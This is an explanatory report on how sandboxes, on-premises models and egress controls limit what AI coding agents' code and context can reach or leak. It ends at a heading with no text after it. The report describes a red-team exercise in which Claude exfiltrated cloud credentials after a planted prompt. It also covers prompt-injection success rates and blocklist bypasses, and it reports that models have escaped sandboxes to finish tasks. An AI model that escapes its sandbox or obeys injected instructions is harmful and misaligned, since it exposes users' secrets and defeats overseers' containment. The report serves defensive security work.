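# Sandboxes and On-Premises Deployment for AI Agents: Containing Their Code and Limiting What Leaves Through APIs

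## How an agent's code and data cross boundaries

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Coding agents use this loop to write software and run it to see whether it works. Data can leave such a system by two routes. First, the code an agent writes, which often runs before any person has read it, can reach whatever files, passwords and network connections are available on the machine running it. Second, the agent's working material is sent to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers.

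Organisations have two main defences against this. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change and contact. On-premises deployment means running the model on hardware that the organisation controls. They control different flows of data, and an organisation can have either without the other. A company with an excellent sandbox may still send its source code to a model provider, and a company that runs its own model without a sandbox may still let generated code delete a database.

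### The parts of an agent and where they run

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In practice, an agent consists of a model, an agent loop, tools and, in carefully built agents, a sandbox.

The model only turns text into text; it cannot open a file or start a program. The agent loop, or harness, is the ordinary program around it. The loop sends the model its context (all the text the model should take into account), receives the reply and carries out any tool calls in it, which are requests for actions such as running a command or reading a file. The sandbox encloses some or all of the tools that perform these actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) treats the model as untrusted, so its reply is only a request,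 and the loop's permission rules or a person decide whether the command runs.

Pirch and colleagues present the loop as an algorithm. The program starts a list with the standing instructions and the user's request, sends the whole list to the model and appends the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result and sends the list again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a maximum number of steps. Whatever enters the list normally stays there for the rest of the task, so the model's operator receives it again with each later call.

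These parts can run on separate machines. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* advises keeping the loop in trusted infrastructure, next to approvals and audit logs, and giving the sandbox only narrow credentials. Some developers put the loop inside the sandbox instead. OpenAI says in *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents* that this can work, but that it places the controlling program in the same environment as the code it is supposed to control.

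Anthropic offers several arrangements, which differ in where the agent and its tools run. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can run on the developer's own machine. In the web version, Anthropic clones the customer's repository to a virtual machine that it manages, and keeps the customer's GitHub credentials outside that machine. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a third arrangement, in which the agent's loop stays on Anthropic's servers while the tools run on the customer's. Customers can also run the whole Claude Managed Agents service on their own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*.

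### A failing test at a bank

Suppose a bank runs a coding agent's loop on one of its own machines and uses a model hosted by an outside provider. A developer asks the agent to find out why the test of the overdraft-fee calculation fails and fix the problem.

A coding agent sends its first request out of the bank before it has opened any source file, and the developer's prompt is a tiny part of that request. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted the first request from 1,886 releases of five coding agents. In the latest release of each agent, the request ran from about 29,000 to 125,000 characters, and their 21-character test prompt made up less than 0.1% of it. The rest was instructions, tool definitions, and facts about the environment such as the date and the working directory. Most of this is the vendor's own text and reveals nothing about a customer,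 but the agents were run in an empty folder. In a working repository, the request also includes the customer's text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, adds instructions supplied by the user or the project. At the bank, these might name internal systems and describe how the payments code fits together.

The model then replies with tool calls to search the repository, open the failing test, and open the fee module and its configuration. Each result is added to the list. In *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, 0xkato recorded this traffic for a very similar task, in which Codex had to fix a configuration bug, add a test and run the suite. Over ten requests, the request size grew by only 8,200 bytes, from 44,189 to 52,389, but the requests totaled about 483,000 bytes because Codex resends the full history every time. Bolin explains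 that self-contained requests suit customers who have opted out of data retention, because OpenAI then doesn't need to store the conversation between calls.

0xkato also planted marked files to see when their contents would leave the machine. Listing the folder put only file names into the next request. A file's text was sent only after the agent opened it, and very long files were sent only in part. The same happened with a fake password file and with files on the repository's ignore list. That list only keeps files out of version control, so a bank can't rely on it to keep secrets from the model. 0xkato tested one version of one agent and used scripted replies instead of a real model, so the recordings are better evidence of how data leaves than of how much. Real sessions send more per step.

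Next the model requests a test run, which creates a different kind of exposure because the command executes the bank's code, the agent's edits and every library that either of them loads. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that generated code can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment. On a developer's ordinary machine, that could include saved cloud passwords, a test database, the bank's internal package server and the open internet. In a sandbox, it includes what the bank chose to put there. The code can read any password the bank places in the sandbox, even one taken from a secure vault.

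Anthropic ran into this problem in its own service. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept credentials in the same container as the generated code, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. The engineers moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. Even a sound sandbox may cover less than its owner assumes. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the agent's own command tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If the bank has connected its ticketing system through such a server, the sandbox does not cover that connection.

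The test fails again and prints an error, which may include an account number from the sample data. The loop appends the error to the list and sends it to the provider, so data from the test run leaves the bank even if the test had no network connection.

The model returns text for the developer and more tool calls, which contain the corrected code. It also produces hidden reasoning, the intermediate text that comes before its answer and that providers usually withhold. Codex receives a readable summary of this reasoning and an encrypted block, which it stores and sends back with the next request for OpenAI's servers to decrypt. When the list grows too long, another OpenAI service condenses it and again returns part of the result in encrypted form. The bank therefore keeps some of the agent's working material on its own machines but cannot inspect it.

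### Two boundaries

The example contains two boundaries. The execution boundary lies between the agent's code and everything that code can reach: files, other programs, the machine underneath, the network. The API boundary lies between the agent's context and the model's operator. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another.)

A sandbox limits what crosses the execution boundary. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes two ways this protection can fail. The first is a failure of permissions inside an intact sandbox, where a correctly isolated process destroys work it can access but has no permission to destroy. The bank's agent might delete the failing test this way. The second is an escape from the sandbox, after which no approval rule can contain the process and the agent might reach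 the payments server.

None of this limits what the model's operator receives, even in Anthropic's split arrangement, where the customer owns the sandbox. Anthropic promises in its announcement that "files and repositories don't leave" the customer's perimeter. Its technical documentation, *Self-hosted sandboxes*, states that tool inputs and outputs still flow to Anthropic and that session transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. Both statements can be true only if "files" means files as stored objects, because the text of any file the agent opens is a tool output and is sent to Anthropic.

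Moving the model in-house does the reverse. Codex lets its user choose where it sends requests, and 0xkato's recorder was a local server at that address. No outside model received anything, but the agent still read files and ran commands as before. If the bank put its own model at that address, its source code would no longer go to a provider, but the test run would still have access to the same passwords.

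The boundaries meet when the agent's loop runs inside the sandbox, because the loop then needs a connection to the hosted model, and generated code can try to use the same connection. If the loop runs outside, the sandbox can often do without a network.

### Internal state

What the agent holds while it works is its internal state. Little of this is in the model itself. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, trace how developers have moved memory, procedures and coordination out of the model and into the software around it, where they last longer and are easier to inspect. They are also easier to copy. The kinds differ in when they reach a hosted model:

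| Kind of state | At the bank | When it crosses the API boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Vendor's prompt, tool definitions, the bank's project rules | From the first request |
| Files | Fee module, test, configuration | Once the agent opens them |
| Tool results | Search hits, error messages | With the next request, then repeatedly |
| Memory | Notes kept from earlier tasks | When the loop or the agent loads them |
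| Credentials | Repository token, database password | If a command prints them or the agent opens a file that holds them |
| Hidden reasoning | The model's working on the fee bug | Arises at the provider; returns there in encrypted form |

Some of this remains after the task ends. OpenAI's developer tools can separately save the state of the agent's loop, the live sandbox session and a snapshot of the sandbox's files. They can also condense past runs into memory files for later runs. A customer record accidentally included in the fee test may therefore still be in a snapshot months after the developer has closed the ticket.

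### Who might do harm, and who might read

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into three sources. The first is user misuse, whether malicious or careless, such as telling the agent to bypass an annoying check or running a destructive command without understanding it. The second is model misbehaviour, meaning harmful actions that nobody requested; Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task. The third is outside attackers, who may use prompt injection or attack the agent's loop and its network software by conventional means.

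Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as instructions. At the bank, it could be in library documentation that the agent reads while repairing the test. The agent is vulnerable because the list described above puts the developer's request and the stranger's documentation side by side as text. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mixed trusted and untrusted material in this way. Written warnings to the model offer limited protection, since the model has to interpret them too, and later text can override them.

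Hostile text can even arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup work but contained a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the outgoing message. In *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, OpenAI similarly advises developers to design on the assumption that such attempts will happen.

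Besides these active threats, some parties may simply be able to read what crosses the API boundary. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) models the provider as curious but not malicious: it logs requests, may keep them, and does not single out a particular customer. The company that rents the provider its servers may be in a similar position. Other customers could see the bank's data if isolation between accounts fails, or if the provider trains a model on the bank's prompts and the model later repeats them. Encryption hides the content of a request from network observers, but not its timing or volume. Governments can compel the provider to disclose whatever it holds.

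That last exposure depends on what the provider keeps. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't keep prompts or outputs by default, except for a group of models that require 30 days' retention, including Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest on the market. Under the stricter terms in *Zero data retention*, Anthropic may still keep data where the law requires it, or for up to two years after a flagged violation of its usage policy.

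### Four views on where to put the main defence

Some people would isolate the code so thoroughly that it hardly matters what the agent attempts. Others think a useful agent always needs some connections, so they would put most of their effort into checking everything that leaves. A third group would run the model in-house so that no outside party reads the data. A fourth would stay with a hosted model for its quality and its operator's security staff, and rely on contracts and on hardware designed to keep even the operator from reading the data.

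Few organisations would choose one and ignore the rest, but money and attention are limited, and the order of priority turns on four disputed points:

- whether isolation holds against the most capable agents, which can search for flaws in the sandbox themselves;
- whether data leaks through the connections that an organisation has deliberately permitted;
- how much a hosted model's API reveals, to the provider and to others, when everyone keeps to the agreed terms;
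- whether moving the model in-house reduces total exposure, or mostly hands the bank a new set of servers to defend, and at what cost in money and model quality.

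## The case for isolating the code

Many engineers would make the sandbox the main defence because the usual alternative, asking a person to approve each action, works badly. They disagree about how strong the sandbox has to be.

### Why approval by people fails

Claude Code at first let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless. But 62% of users had at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began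 with the checks off. A developer writing for Docker, the container company, recalls letting Claude Code rewrite hundreds of files on a laptop and admits they wouldn't have noticed a tampered build script.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than a bank's developer would be, and Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product. Even so, the drop within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

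An organisation could replace the person with a list of forbidden commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, one of which tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A shell offers many ways to write the same action, and a list covers only those its writer thought of.

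A second model makes a better reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode passes risky actions to a classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment above. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts on each of three Claude models running in this mode, and none succeeded. The classifier does worse when the agent is merely overeager. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to a specific destructive step.

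People who favour isolation can accept all of these results and still argue that a defence which works most of the time will eventually fail against an attacker who can keep trying. On one benchmark of prompt injection, single attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. A sandbox rule gives the same result each time the agent tries an action, whatever led it to try. Anthropic itself describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

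A sandbox also removes most of the permission prompts, because commands that stay within its limits need no approval. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use, though that figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. But Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine weakens the isolation.

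### Following one file through each sandbox

Suppose that a library loaded by the bank's overdraft-fee test tries to open the file that holds the developer's cloud password. The library can't reach the disk directly, so it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel follows the file path given in the call, checks whether the current user may read the file, and if so returns a number that the library uses to read it. The agent runs under the developer's account, so without a sandbox the kernel grants the request.

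Linux has several mechanisms that change this outcome, and most sandboxes combine them. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. With a mount namespace, the kernel looks for the path in a separate tree of folders. If the sandbox's builder left the home folder out of that tree, the library gets an error that no such file exists. Other namespaces hide the machine's other processes or its network connections.

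Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use. They have no effect on the attempt to open the password file. Edera, in *Containers Don't Contain*, denies that cgroups provide any security at all. This is too strong, since they do stop generated code from exhausting the machine, but they don't protect data. (Edera sells a stronger form of isolation, as do several of the companies quoted below.)

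Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can stop a process from mounting disks, opening raw network sockets or tracing other processes, and tianpan.co (2026) recommends it even inside a virtual machine as a second line of defence. But it can't distinguish opening the password file from opening the fee module, because the call contains only a pointer to the path in the library's memory, and the filter doesn't follow pointers. A supervising program could read the path, but another thread might change it after the check and before the kernel uses it.

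Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, solves this problem inside the kernel. Before the untrusted code starts, the program that launches it gives the kernel a list of folders the code may read or write. The kernel applies the list to the file it finds at a path, so the code can't get around the restrictions by changing the path's text. Landlock doesn't need administrator rights, which developers may not have on company laptops.

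Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux, a small tool that builds a restricted view of the system out of namespaces. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in mechanism through which the kernel checks a program's requests against a set of rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the project folder but can read the entire computer except for certain denied folders. The library can therefore open the password file unless it is in one of those folders. If it can, protecting the password depends on the network rule, which lets traffic leave the sandbox only through a proxy that admits approved domains. The bank could close the gap by denying access to the whole home folder except the project folder.

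A process sandbox of this kind fails if the code exploits a flaw in the host's kernel or if the sandbox's rules are too permissive. Permission to use Docker's control socket, for instance, effectively gives the code control of the whole host. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files rely on its permission system. Some software, including Docker, doesn't work inside the sandbox. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block bubblewrap until an administrator adds an exception. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, so a bank would have to change that setting to make the sandbox compulsory.

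*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervising program that handles the cases a fixed rule can't decide. For example, when the library opens a file for writing, the supervisor can redirect the changes to a separate folder, where the user can inspect them before accepting or discarding them. On an ordinary six-core computer, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time, and the Redis database ran as fast inside it as outside. The typical round trip for messages that had to pass through the supervisor rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply.

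A container uses the same kernel mechanisms and adds an image, a ready-made tree of folders with the program and everything it needs. The library's request still goes to the host's kernel, but the path leads into the image, which holds no password file unless someone put it there. Code can get out through a careless configuration or a flaw in the kernel or the software that sets up the container. Rashidi cites Leaky Vessels, a 2024 case in which the setup software left open a reference to a folder on the host that let a malicious container reach the host's files, until a patch removed it. In Wang and Zheng's tests, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command, and Redis ran at about 76% of its normal speed.

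gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program. It receives the library's request, carries out most of the work itself, and uses only a small part of the host's kernel. Code that wants to escape has to find a flaw in gVisor and then usually another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can still reach. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, as Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, notes. Compatibility was long the other objection. To answer it, Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agents with the Chrome browser, graphics processors and even Docker inside gVisor. Docker needed special settings, and one group of services needed fixed network addresses because gVisor didn't support their usual way of finding each other. The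 demonstration shows that demanding software can run in gVisor, though not how often ordinary build tools fail there.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor uses the processor to keep the microVM's memory separate from the host's. When the library tries to open the password file, the microVM's kernel looks for it on a virtual disk, and the host receives only requests to read numbered blocks of that disk. The password isn't on that disk unless someone copied it there. Even code with full control of the microVM's kernel has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or a virtual device to reach the host.

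Firecracker, which Amazon released in 2018, is the best-known system for running microVMs. It starts quickly because it leaves out most of the old hardware that traditional virtual machines emulate. Browserbase reports that Firecracker adds less than 5 MiB of memory overhead per machine, can create 150 machines a second on one host, and reduces speed by roughly 2–8%. Ghumare points out in *Why agent sandboxes are converging on libkrun, not Firecracker* that Firecracker can't run directly on a Mac, so makers of desktop agents use other hypervisors. Kata Containers runs each container, or small group of containers, in a microVM and lets operators keep their usual container tools.

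WebAssembly, by contrast, is a format for compiled programs that has no instruction for making a system call. The library can only call functions that the surrounding program, the runtime, provides. If the runtime offers no function for opening files, or one limited to the project folder, the library has no way to request the password. An escape requires a flaw in the runtime or in a function it provides. However, developers have to compile everything to this format first. shayonj (2026), in *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, considers it unfit for arbitrary code because Python's interpreter and all its compiled extensions would have to be converted. A reader replied that WebAssembly versions of Python already exist. These help with self-contained scripts, but the bank's test suite probably relies on tools and database drivers that nobody has converted.

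| Technique | What code must break to reach the host | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, or a rule that is too generous | About 6 ms for Sandlock, measured by Wang and Zheng |
| Container | The host's kernel, the setup software or a careless configuration | About 260 ms for Docker, from the same test |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then usually a small part of the host's | About 200 ms, listed by Wang and Zheng but not measured |
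| Firecracker microVM | The hypervisor or its virtual devices | About 125 ms, according to Browserbase |
| WebAssembly | The runtime or a function it provides | No separate system to start |

The times come from different machines and cover different steps. Sandlock's and Docker's include running a command, while Firecracker's ends when the first program inside the microVM starts. Commercial services report times of a similar order of magnitude. Pillar Security's comparison of 14 sandbox products for coding agents lists about 90 milliseconds for Daytona's containers and about 150 for E2B's Firecracker microVMs. So a microVM can start as quickly as a container, and a tenth of a second's delay matters only if the agent creates a new sandbox for every command.

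### How strong the sandbox has to be

Wang and Zheng argue for light process sandboxes because a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute during a single task, often on a developer's own computer, alongside the editor, source code and tools it needs. A sandbox that starts in milliseconds can wrap each command separately and give each one different rights. For example, installing a library needs the network, but running the tests afterwards may not. Sandlock can also connect two commands so that the first reads private data without network access and passes only its output to the second. The kernel enforces this separation, but a compromised first command could still hide data in its output.

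Fine-grained rules matter because the typical problem, in decodebytes's view, is a well-meaning agent that makes a confident mistake with real credentials. That calls for a rule such as "read the source folder but not the secrets folder", which a hypervisor can't enforce because it works with whole disks rather than individual files. A microVM around a complete copy of the bank's repository wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the failing test.

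Light sandboxes are also easier to inspect. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, and Anthropic has published the source of Claude Code's sandbox. The programmer Simon Willison often complains that makers document their sandbox products too poorly for anyone to judge how far to trust them. But an auditor who reads all of Sandlock's code has checked only the part that sets the rules. Linux enforces those rules, and it has 40 million lines of code, according to shayonj's essay.

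The argument for a separate kernel is that containers and process sandboxes on one host share its network code, file caches and memory management, so a flaw in any of these can expose every container and sandbox on the host. Stronger designs move this complex code inside the sandbox and leave a simple interface to the host. E2B, which sells microVM sandboxes, gives the example of Copy Fail, a flaw in a rarely used cryptographic feature of the Linux kernel. E2B warns that on a shared host, one customer's container might have been able to alter another customer's cached files until the operator patched the kernel. E2B's own microVMs use a kernel built without the feature.

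This example supports the argument less strongly than E2B suggests, because a seccomp filter can block the same feature, and E2B recommends this to operators of containers. But with a container, someone has to block the feature before the flaw becomes known. Edera adds that finding such a flaw once took rare skill, while an attacker can now ask an AI model to do it. If that is right, operators will have less time to patch, and a design that exposes most of the shared kernel becomes riskier. Experiments in which models try to break out of sandboxes test this claim.

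The strictest writers reject any design that relies on the host's kernel. Marina Moore of Edera told a conference in 2026 that containers are "not a security boundary", according to *Your Container Is Not a Sandbox*. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* accepts only hardware virtualisation, so it excludes gVisor along with containers, even though an attacker usually needs an additional flaw to get through gVisor. Virtual machines also differ in how much host software they expose. Edera argues that the common combination of QEMU and KVM gives the code inside a large amount to attack. Edera's *CVE-2026-24834* blames a flaw in Kata Containers on a design that trusted the virtual machine to behave correctly. Edera competes with both, but its criticism shows that the connections builders leave to the host limit how well a microVM isolates code.

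There is little disagreement that a service running many customers' code on the same machines needs strong isolation. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from what Sandlock defends against, and they write that for hostile customers on shared machines "a microVM remains the right answer". The disputed case is the developer's laptop, which has only one user, who wants the agent to work with local files and tools. But if a prompt injection takes over the agent, the laptop is running a stranger's code, and an escape would expose everything the developer can reach. decodebytes is probably right that mistakes are more common than attacks, but an organisation also has to consider how much damage each could do.

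Some engineers avoid the dispute by using both. Jarkko Sakkinen, writing on the Linux kernel developers' social network, advises running the agent in a fine-grained process sandbox, mainly to protect files in the home folder, and wrapping that in a second layer. Stapelberg (2026) runs agents in a virtual machine that keeps only the folders he explicitly shares, and he can discard it if malware gets in. Virtual machines also let agents start their own containers, which they often need to do. Docker recommends microVMs for autonomous software that needs Docker's full capabilities but can't be trusted with the host, according to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*.

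Nobody has settled by measurement which isolation design to choose. Rashidi found that researchers test the designs against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. The choice therefore rests on reasoning about architecture, on individual flaws, and on figures from companies that sell one of the designs.

### Three designs from one company

Anthropic uses three kinds of isolation for the same family of models, depending on where the code runs and who supervises it.

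In the claude.ai chat service, generated code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The user's computer isn't at risk because none of the code runs there, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems and keep customers' sessions isolated from each other. This design also makes the code less useful, because it can't reach files on the user's machine and the container's files last only for the session.

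Claude Code has to run in the developer's working environment, so Anthropic gave it the process sandbox described above. The design assumes that the user can read a shell command and judge a request to exceed the sandbox's limits. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to run it outside the sandbox, and a tired developer may agree, though an administrator can disable this exception. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They supervise the direction of the work instead of each step. Checking each step becomes harder as commands grow longer and several agents run at once.

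A coding agent can be vulnerable before the user starts supervising it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's files before the user had said whether to trust the folder. In the clearest case, a downloaded repository could include a settings file that ran an attacker's command at start-up, before the consent check. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration.

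Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work, and most of its users can't judge shell commands. Anthropic therefore chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement, a full virtual machine that uses the hypervisors built into macOS and Windows. The machine can access only the folder that the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. Passwords stay in the host's protected store. Users can make a shared folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. These options partly answer the complaint that virtual machines don't support rules about files, but they apply to whole folders. The software that shares the folders must also be correct. If it checks a path before it resolves shortcuts, a shortcut inside the shared folder can give the machine access to files outside it.

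At first the whole agent, including its loop, ran inside the virtual machine. No program outside could grant an exception, so neither a prompt injection nor a tired user could obtain one. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't run to help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept the generated code inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the code can reach. It also moved out the local tool servers that users install, which often need access to other programs on the computer. The virtual machine no longer restricts those servers, so administrators have to decide which of them to trust.

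Companies also objected that the virtual machine containing Claude keeps out endpoint detection software, which many of them install to watch the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Their security teams see only a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A bank that has to show regulators what happens on its machines might therefore prefer a process sandbox, which is weaker but runs each command as an ordinary process that the detection software can inspect.

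Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp it uses have been dependable, while the parts it built itself have failed. In the most serious of these failures, a network filter let data leave through a permitted connection while the virtual machine remained intact. This is one company's account of the incidents it knows about, so it cannot rule out undiscovered flaws. It is still a reason for a bank to prefer established isolation software to software it builds itself.

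### What coding agents use in practice

Most of these techniques are free and some are built into the operating system, but many agents don't use them. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Five relied on Docker containers: SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover and Prometheus. Aider, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI ran commands in the user's shell with no isolation. Only OpenAI's Codex used the operating system's own sandboxing, with bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.

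The remaining four take other approaches. Cline records the project's state after each action so that the user can undo mistakes, but this can't retrieve data that has already left the machine. Moatless Tools keeps its edits in memory. mini-swe-agent starts a fresh shell for each command, which clears the shell's settings but doesn't protect files. Agentless never lets the model run commands of its own choosing, so there is much less to contain.

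The agents without containers or an operating-system sandbox mostly depend on the user's approval. Gemini CLI and OpenCode apply rules about which tools need permission, and Aider relies on the user to review each change. This is weak protection, given how rarely Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command. Codex, which does have a sandbox, adds a second model that scores the risk of each action from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 80. Rombaut's survey lists none of the 13 agents as using gVisor or a microVM. It covers only fixed versions of open-source agents, so it doesn't reflect later changes or closed-source products such as Claude Code.

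Stronger isolation is more common on servers, where specialists can set it up once for many users. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, has a project for this called Agent Sandbox. Podala Narasimha describes it as a standard way to request an isolated environment with a stable identity, in which an agent can run generated code. The isolation itself comes from gVisor or Kata, whichever the operator chooses. The operator can also keep a pool of sandboxes already started so that new sessions don't have to wait.

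Podala Narasimha recommends configuring the sandbox as if an attacker already controlled the agent. Each session gets its own sandbox, which the operator deletes afterwards so that nothing passes from one user to the next. The code runs without administrator rights, can't change the system files, and holds no credentials for Kubernetes. The sandbox normally has no outside connection. When a task needs one, Podala Narasimha would send the traffic through a proxy that inspects it and ask a person to approve it, which brings back some of the human review that the sandbox was meant to reduce. He offers no measurements of how well this configuration resists attack or how much it slows the code.

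## The case for controlling what leaves

In the Anthropic exercise described earlier, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee had pasted in a phishing email's prompt, which told Claude to read the file where Amazon's tools store a user's cloud keys, encode the contents and post them to an external server. Claude didn't have to break out of anything to do this, because coding agents routinely read files and make web requests.

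Most defences had nothing to detect. A classifier compares the agent's actions with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. The employee already trusted the prompt, so they might well have approved a request for permission too. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same script would also have carried it out. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped if it held the credentials and had an open internet connection.

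Limits on which files the agent can read and on outbound traffic (egress) would have stopped the theft, because they apply regardless of why the agent acts. The file limit protects only the files someone thought to exclude. The egress limit protects everything the agent can read, but only from being sent to unapproved destinations.

The exercise also created a new hazard, because Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, which some internal agents read. After someone pointed this out, the staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

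People who put egress first argue that most useful agents hold secrets and have network access. Pirch and colleagues list what the popular OpenClaw assistant needs in order to act for a user: keys for the model, logins for the user's accounts, local files, and plugins for outside services. Code that holds a secret and has an open connection can leak the secret without escaping from its virtual machine. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) writes that isolation without egress control "contains the process, not its consequences". Tuttle was writing for Vercel, a hosting company that sells sandboxes with a built-in firewall, but the argument applies to any vendor's firewall.

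### One request on its way out

Suppose the bank's agent decides the overdraft-fee test needs a newer date library and runs a command to download it from a public package server. That request, like all traffic from the sandbox, has to pass a checkpoint outside it that the code inside can't alter or switch off. On Vercel's machines, the host redirects every outgoing connection and name lookup to a firewall, invisibly to the program. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the sandbox no network except a socket that leads to an egress proxy, the program that controls what may leave, so a tool that ignores the proxy can't connect.

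The command contains the package server's name, but connecting requires a numeric address, so the command first looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS). The checkpoint can refuse to look up any name that isn't on its list. It must do this even if it blocks every later connection, because a program can put data in a made-up name, and the lookup can carry that name to a server run by the domain's owner.

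Next, the command opens a connection to the address it received. The checkpoint can compare the address and port with permitted ranges. This check works for any kind of traffic and suits the bank's internal network, where an administrator can close off all the payments servers together. The check is too crude for the public internet, where, as Vercel notes, a few addresses serve thousands of domains. If the bank permits the package server's address, it may also permit strangers' websites that share it.

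The two sides then set up encryption. The program's first message normally includes the host's name unencrypted, so that a shared server knows which certificate to present. Vercel's firewall reads this name and rejects an unapproved host before opening any connection to the outside. Vercel chose this method over a web proxy because a proxy breaks connections to common databases. The program could send a false name, so the firewall also checks the address. Once encryption starts, the firewall can see how much data passes and when, but it can't read the data.

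To see more, the checkpoint has to intercept the encrypted traffic. It presents its own certificate, which the operator has set the sandbox to trust, so the program encrypts its request for the checkpoint instead of the package server. The checkpoint decrypts the request and can read the path, headers, content and method, which is usually GET for fetching data and POST for sending it. The bank could then allow GET requests for package files and refuse uploads to the same server. But the checkpoint would also handle passwords and documents in plain text, which would make it an attractive target. Tuttle says that Vercel intercepts only the domains whose rules require it, and that each sandbox gets its own certificate authority, which Vercel discards when the sandbox stops.

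If the request passes, the checkpoint opens a second encrypted connection to the package server and forwards the request. It can change the request first, for example by adding a password. It can also send the request through the bank's own proxy, along with a signed token that identifies the sandbox. That proxy might strip out account numbers, scan the package for malware or keep a record for auditors. The reply returns by the same route, and Anthropic's proxies can inspect it before it enters the model's context, since a downloaded file may contain a prompt injection.

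### Choosing which requests to permit

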